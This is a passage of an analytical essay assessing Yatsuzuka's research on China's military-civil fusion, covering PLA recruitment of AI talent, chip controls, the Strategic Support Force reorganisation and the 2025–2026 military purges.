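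Yatsuzuka is less sure that China can keep its best people. He cites data from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which tracked where top AI researchers studied and worked. Nearly half took their first degrees in China, but about half of those went abroad for graduate study, mostly to the United States. Of the Chinese students who earned doctorates in countries such as the United States, nearly half stayed there to work. But between MacroPolo's 2019 and 2022 surveys, the share of top researchers who came from China rose, and the share who worked there rose quickly.

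Companies are major employers of these researchers in the United States, but in China, Yatsuzuka notes, the major employers are universities and research institutes. He suggests that political control may be the reason. Xi's government has tightened its hold on society and become warier of large language models, so working at a private AI company carries a risk that may deter candidates who have other offers.

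The dates don't fit the part about language models well. MacroPolo's second survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November made such models a political question, and China issued its main rules on generative AI in 2023. Beijing's earlier campaign against big technology companies would fit the dates better. MacroPolo also identifies top researchers by their papers at a leading machine-learning conference, which favours universities over firms that keep their work private. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous worldwide, in the same week that Yatsuzuka published his commentary. Its success shows that a private Chinese firm could assemble a very strong team under those controls, though one company can't refute a claim about the whole labour market.

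If he is right about where the talent works, that could suit the PLA, because the state runs the universities and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology directly oversees the Seven Sons. Private firms made up most of the PLA's AI suppliers in 2020, but if the leading researchers mostly worked elsewhere, the small firms may be better at turning known methods into products than at finding new ones.

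To bring researchers home, the party launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, offering money and posts in China to scientists overseas, many of them Chinese-born. Recruits worked in many fields and mostly went to civilian institutions, so the plan could enlarge the pool of experts available to the PLA without recruiting for it directly. The plan may have contributed to the growth in MacroPolo's figures, but better salaries and laboratories in China could also explain it.

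### Civilians inside the army's laboratories

The PLA can also hire civilians directly. In September 2017 the authorities revised the rules for its civilian staff for the first time in 12 years, expanding the work they could do and improving their pay. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, recommended recruiting more highly qualified people from civilian society.

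Yatsuzuka finds the effect at the Academy of Military Science, where recruitment of civilian researchers rose steeply from 2018 to 2020, according to estimates by Kai Lin Tay of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. One of the academy's bodies, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, recruited 50 in 2020 and then another 100. The heading of the Chinese notice he cites for the second figure refers to more than 100 additional recruitment posts, so the figure may count vacancies rather than hires. The academy's total also covers institutes for medicine, law and chemical defence, and he gives no separate number for AI.

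Yatsuzuka attributes the increase to the reforms and sees it as a sign that the PLA is opening up, but he also thinks it suggests that the PLA has difficulty training enough experts of its own. The inference about training is reasonable but hard to check without knowing how many specialists the military's own universities produce. Even an army with plenty of qualified officers might prefer civilians for research because they don't need military careers.

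### The balloon case

Yatsuzuka applied his argument to balloons in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Beijing said it was a civilian airship for weather research. The NIDS publication list has two articles by him on the subject from that month. He wrote one alone for Think China, a Singapore-based magazine, and the other, *China's militarisation of meteorological balloons*, with Tilla Hoja and Albert Zhang for The Strategist. The case has little to do with AI, but it follows a technology through the civilian bodies that developed it.

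The three authors cite the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Meteorological Administration, civilian bodies that run balloon programmes and also work with the PLA. In 2019 the Meteorological Administration adopted a 15-year plan that included more military-civil fusion and instruments on long-distance balloons. Their main commercial example is Kuang-Chi, a Shenzhen advanced-materials company. In 2015 it tested a near-space balloon from a New Zealand dairy farm, and one of its blimps collected data on more than 2,000 ships in the South China Sea. Such data could help a coastguard with rescue work or a navy to find enemy warships.

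The general point about dual use is better supported than the link between Kuang-Chi and the balloon over America. Yatsuzuka and his co-authors call the company a "strong candidate" for having contributed to the balloon, mainly because photographs of it resemble the company's products and few Chinese teams have the technology. They cite no contract for that balloon. They also write that, in China, only the PLA and the two civilian bodies could operate a balloon of that type and size, but their table lists Kuang-Chi as the only Chinese organization with the long-endurance type they think it was.

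## How well does Yatsuzuka think the policy works, and what limits it?

Yatsuzuka thinks military-civil fusion has given the PLA useful results, but fewer than Xi wanted. His judgement became harsher. In the conclusions he wrote for the NIDS report in 2020, he credited the policy with "certain outcomes", including some in weapons development. Two years later, in The Strategist's *China faces major challenges in achieving goal of global technological pre-eminence*, he wrote that the policy did not appear to be going as the government had hoped.

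### The carrier and other successes

The most concrete success in the NIDS chapter is the Shandong, the first aircraft carrier that China built itself. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka cite Wang Changhai, the party secretary of the Dalian shipbuilding company, who said that 412 of the 532 companies and other bodies that helped make the ship's major equipment and parts came from the civilian sector. That is a "fusion rate" of 77%.

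This figure doesn't measure private participation, because the 412 include state-owned enterprises and research institutes as well as private companies, and the chapter doesn't count them separately. The rate also gives a maker of cabin furniture the same weight as a maker of radars. Without a figure for an earlier warship, it is hard to tell whether the policy changed anything, since shipyards have always bought a lot from ordinary industry.

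Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka also reproduce a list of ten fusion achievements from Xinhua, the state news agency. It includes the BeiDou satellite navigation system, a driverless vehicle, a small tracked robot that carries a gun, and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, then ranked the fastest in the world. But Xinhua published the list in October 2015, only seven months after Xi made fusion a national strategy and more than a year before he set up the Central Commission to direct it. Most of these projects must have started under earlier leaders. The list is therefore better evidence that China's military and civilian sectors already shared technology than that Xi's version of the policy works.

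In his conclusions, Yatsuzuka claims only that new companies that cooperate with the government and the military in cyber, space and maritime technology are improving rapidly. The State Council named those three fields as priorities for fusion in December 2017. AI has uses in all of them, but none of his examples from 2020 shows a civilian AI product that made a Chinese unit fight better.

### Problems inside China

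Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka rely mainly on Chinese critics for their account of the policy's failings. A research centre at the PLA's National Defense University complained that defence officials and other officials saw fusion differently, that lower-level bodies did not work together as the leadership intended, and that supply and demand were badly matched. Jiang Luming, the professor who had warned about strained defence resources, called cooperation between military authorities and local governments "fragmented", with each side acting on its own. Poor communication also left the military and regional companies wanting different things. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka conclude that Xi had largely finished building the structure at the top, but that deep problems remained in daily operation. PLA academics seem unlikely to invent failures in a policy that Xi leads himself, although specialists in fusion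 also have reasons to ask for more of it.

Defence pricing works against one of the policy's main aims, saving money. Chinese law guarantees defence contractors a profit in proportion to their costs. If the rate were 5%, a contractor would earn 5 yuan on a part that cost 100 yuan to make, but only 4 yuan if it made the part for 80. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka add that the contractors are closed organizations with loose control of costs, and say they saw no move to change the law. The problem is probably worse for large weapons programmes than for AI software, because many of the AI contracts that CSET studied went to competitive bidding.

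In his 2021 commentary, Yatsuzuka writes that weak protection of intellectual property also makes private companies hesitate to take military work. This matters a good deal for AI companies, whose main assets may be code and data that a customer can copy. In August 2020 the defence ministry described a 58-item reform of military policy. One of the planned laws would cover how the state treats and pays private firms that develop equipment.

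Legislators addressed some of these concerns when they revised the National Defence Law in December 2020. Article 34 now commits the defence industry to innovation and to technology under China's own control. In Article 35, the state promises to speed up independent research with the best resources in society, improve the defence intellectual property system and put the results of defence research to wider use. Yatsuzuka reads the changes as an attempt to mobilize private resources and lower the barriers firms face. But a promise to improve the intellectual property system won't help a firm much in a dispute with the PLA unless there are detailed rules and a court or an official willing to enforce them.

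Chinese lawmakers have been discussing a broader fusion law since 2012. The army already had regulations on market entry, procurement and equipment, but these lacked the force of a statute from the National People's Congress, the national legislature. In September 2018 the legislature's standing committee listed fusion among the subjects it planned to legislate on soon. The Central Commission adopted an opinion on the legal framework the next month. In 2020 Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka thought a law was close. They suggested using how quickly it passed as a measure of Xi's political skill, since the National Defense Mobilization Law had taken nearly 30 years.

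By May 2021, China still had not passed a military-civil fusion law. Yatsuzuka, citing the American analysts Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai as well as his own chapter, took the delay as a sign of conflicting interests and of private firms' distrust of the government. He doesn't return to the law in his 2024 and 2025 articles on the military. Another possible reason for the delay follows from his own account. If the leadership stopped using the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2019 because it alarmed foreigners, passing a law with that phrase in its title would have defeated the purpose. In that case, the state could put the same rules into laws with other titles, and the missing law is weaker evidence of deadlock than he supposed.

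### The military-civil fusion dilemma

Yatsuzuka's most distinctive argument is that the policy damages the foreign exchange on which China's technology still depends. He set out the idea in the 2020 conclusions and named it the "military-civil fusion dilemma" the following year. It runs as follows:

1. China depends on American and other foreign companies for some core technologies, and the PLA fears that this dependence could be fatal in a war.
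2. Xi's government therefore promotes home-made technology and draws private firms and civilian researchers into military work.
3. Many of those firms and researchers have partners, customers or teachers abroad. Foreign governments begin to suspect that civilian contacts with them will help the PLA.
4. These governments restrict exports, investment and research visits.
5. China loses exchanges that it needs in order to develop core technologies, which leaves it dependent for longer or makes it push self-reliance harder.

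Xi has conceded the need for exchange. In April 2016 he said at the University of Science and Technology of China that no country could solve every problem of innovation alone.

The NIDS chapter gives a good example of why foreign governments became suspicious. In 2008 a subsidiary of a Chinese state railway manufacturer took over Dynex, a British maker of power semiconductors, which control large electric currents. According to a 2019 report by C4ADS, an American research group, the subsidiary later gave the Chinese navy technical help through its affiliates. That help reportedly contributed to a railgun and an electromagnetic catapult for launching aircraft from carriers. An official who checked only whether the buyer made weapons would have seen a maker of train parts. The takeover came seven years before Xi's national strategy, so foreign governments would have had this problem without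 the strategy.

American export controls had relied on classifying goods as civilian or military, then checking who would use them and for what. US defence officials feared that fusion made this classification useless. In August 2018 Congress allowed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which had mainly reviewed deals that gave foreigners control of American companies, to also review smaller stakes in firms with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive information. A law passed that month extended export controls to emerging technologies, including knowledge and software. Washington also added more Chinese companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

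European governments moved more slowly. The Chinese appliance maker Midea's purchase of the German robot manufacturer KUKA in 2016 made them worry about losing dual-use technology. In March 2019 the EU approved a system for screening foreign investment, but Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka consider it weaker than the American one because it is mainly a way to share information and leaves decisions to each member state.

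The chain convincingly describes how suspicion spreads from armies to companies and laboratories, but it is harder to say how much of the foreign reaction comes from fusion. Iwamoto and Yatsuzuka also mention China's military growth, its wider presence overseas and Made in China 2025, and in 2022 Yatsuzuka added fear of an invasion of Taiwan. Some measures had other causes. Washington's stated reason for sanctioning the PLA's Equipment Development Department in September 2018 was that the department had broken American sanctions on Russia. Many of the controls would probably stay even if China gave up fusion.

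### Chips and self-reliance

Yatsuzuka's main figure for the policy's shortfall is about semiconductors. In the 2022 Strategist article, he wrote that China had aimed to be 70% self-sufficient in making them by 2025, but that one estimate put domestic production below 20%. The estimate came three years before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether China met the target. The two percentages may also measure different things. Marukawa suspected that a similar target covered only Chinese companies. If this one does too, and the estimate includes foreign-owned factories in China, the real gap was wider.

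He had no doubt about China's scientific progress. The same article cites a Japanese government institute that ranked China first for highly cited papers in 2018–2020, up from 13th two decades earlier. But he reproduces figures from a 2018 Chinese study in which income from intellectual property came to 5% of trade for the United States and 0.1% for China. Foreign companies still owned much of the technology that others paid to use.

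Foreign controls could also speed up the self-reliance that fusion is meant to produce. A Chinese company that can buy the best foreign chips has little reason to help a domestic supplier through its early failures. Once it can't buy them, the domestic supplier gains a customer, along with the money and experience to improve. Yatsuzuka describes the government's response, a "whole nation system" for developing core technologies, but he expects the loss of exchange to outweigh it. His argument would be stronger if he compared the two effects over time, because controls may well hurt a country over five years but help it over twenty.

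Chinese AI since 2025 fits his argument only in part. DeepSeek released R1 despite more than two years of tight American chip controls, and the PLA later sought Chinese models like it for its own use. Exchange had not stopped either. Reuters found that Chinese military researchers were training systems on the outputs of American models. Governments can stop a shipment of chips more easily than they can stop people from reading papers or querying a model over the internet, so the dilemma is likely to be sharper for hardware than for software, a distinction Yatsuzuka doesn't draw. The Wire China's article on the PLA's tenders describes attempts to get around chip controls, which suggests that the army still wanted foreign hardware.

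Chinese weapons have improved too. Ogino (2025), in a Japanese conference paper on China's system of defence innovation, starts from the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, where the PLA showed new Chinese-made missiles, fighters and drones. He asks how a country long known for copying and for dependence on Russia managed this so quickly. The parade can't prove that the weapons work well or that civilian firms helped make them, but it is evidence against reading the dilemma to mean that foreign controls would halt Chinese military development. Yatsuzuka claimed only that self-reliance would slow China's development in the long run.

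### The break-up of the Strategic Support Force

In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force and divided its work among three new forces, for aerospace, cyberspace and information support. Yatsuzuka first responded three days later in *New Chinese reform addresses overlaps, reflects challenge of military control* (The Strategist, 2024). He thought the reform reflected a failure of organization rather than a change in Xi's military goals. The old force's space and network departments had both worked on space operations and strategic intelligence, and some of the force's work overlapped with the Joint Staff Department's.

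In January 2025 Yatsuzuka inferred from the break-up that corruption had probably kept the PLA from adopting AI as fast as it had planned. He feared that each service would now develop AI separately, and he expected the people responsible for new technology to have less influence over budgets.

Yatsuzuka's argument that the Strategic Support Force was corrupt rests largely on Ju Qiansheng, its last commander, who disappeared from public view in 2023. In the April 2024 article, Yatsuzuka wrote that if Ju did not become head of the new Cyberspace Force, it would mean that there had been massive corruption in the Strategic Support Force. That does not necessarily follow, because a general can miss a post through age, illness or a quarrel with a superior. In 2025 Yatsuzuka wrote that Ju was still missing, citing a news report from August 2023.

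Wuthnow (2025), a specialist on the PLA at the US National Defense University, disputes both points in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*. He writes that Ju later reappeared and that the authorities neither charged him nor removed him from the army. He adds that Xi kept the Rocket Force, which had severe corruption of its own, so corruption alone can't explain why he abolished the Strategic Support Force. In his view, the force had become an unnecessary layer of management between Xi and sensitive programmes. He thinks it plausible that its leaders also failed to tell China's top leadership about the balloon that crossed the United States in 2023.

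The Strategic Support Force was responsible for supporting tests of new technology and speeding up new kinds of combat power, and Yatsuzuka could not find a successor for that work. He therefore worries that the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force may each buy their own AI systems, which might not share data in a joint operation. But Wuthnow argues that space and cyber troops had stayed in separate compartments even inside the Strategic Support Force. If so, the PLA lost less coordination in the break-up than Yatsuzuka feared, though Wuthnow also warns that the new forces could turn into smaller fiefdoms. *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian research institute Takshashila, emphasizes that the reform brings together expertise in offensive cyber and electromagnetic warfare. This is compatible with Yatsuzuka's worry, since the PLA could unite specialists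 within one field and still separate them from those in another.

Yatsuzuka and Wuthnow judge the new commanders' political influence against different predecessors. Yatsuzuka compares them with the head of the old force, who had the same grade as the chiefs of the army and navy. The new commanders are one grade lower, so he expects them to be less successful in competing for funding. Wuthnow compares the head of the Information Support Force with the officers who ran similar units before, and finds that he has a higher grade and can lobby better for funding and for AI to help commanders make decisions. All three new forces answer directly to the Central Military Commission. The reorganization may therefore have weakened lobbying for technology as a whole but strengthened it for information networks.

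Yatsuzuka overstates how much AI work the reform disturbed. He writes that in 2020 the PLA used AI mostly in the space field or in the Strategic Support Force. In the CSET data behind this claim, the force and the state-owned space company CASC together awarded only about 43% of the AI contracts. Because CASC is a company, the force's break-up did not lower CASC's rank.

### Corruption and the purges of 2025 and 2026

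Yatsuzuka's broader forecast from April 2024 has held up better than his test about Ju. He expected Xi to keep finding corruption, officers to compete for Xi's trust, and the PLA to grow stronger while staying corrupt. CSIS (2026), an American think tank, counted 101 generals and lieutenant generals whom the leadership had purged or possibly purged from 2022 to 20 February 2026. They include 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals at some point in that period. Only 11 of the 52 leading posts that CSIS examined were filled. The 101 include officers who had only gone missing, so some may return, as Ju did.

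The purges have reached people who buy and use the PLA's technology. In June, Phoebe Zhang's *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (2026) reported that the national legislature had removed Xu Xueqiang of the Equipment Development Department. Today.Az's *China removes 6 PLA officers, ex-financial regulator from national legislature* (2026) also names Zhang Minghua of the Cyberspace Force, one of the three forces that replaced Ju's force. These removals fit Yatsuzuka's suspicion that trouble had spread to the new fields of warfare, but CNA's *China strips generals, ex-financial regulator, politburo member of lawmaker posts* (2026) reports that the official notice gave no reason for them.

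In September 2026 the party expelled Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. It accused them of disloyalty as well as corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). By early November only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, according to Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The disloyalty charge makes it risky to use the number of purged officers as a measure of corruption, since some may have been removed for taking bribes on equipment contracts and others because Xi no longer trusted them.

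Yatsuzuka sees secrecy as the link between military-civil fusion and corruption. In 2021 he listed greater openness as a side effect of the policy, but in April 2024 he wrote that fusion had "failed to improve transparency". Both remarks can be true, because a public tender shows companies what the army wants to buy but doesn't let anyone check why an officer chose the winner.

The purges could slow AI adoption if officers become afraid to sign contracts with unfamiliar firms or if posts stay empty for long, but they have not stopped it. The PLA issued its notice for DeepSeek on a cyber range in July 2026, two weeks after the head of its main equipment department lost his seat in the legislature.
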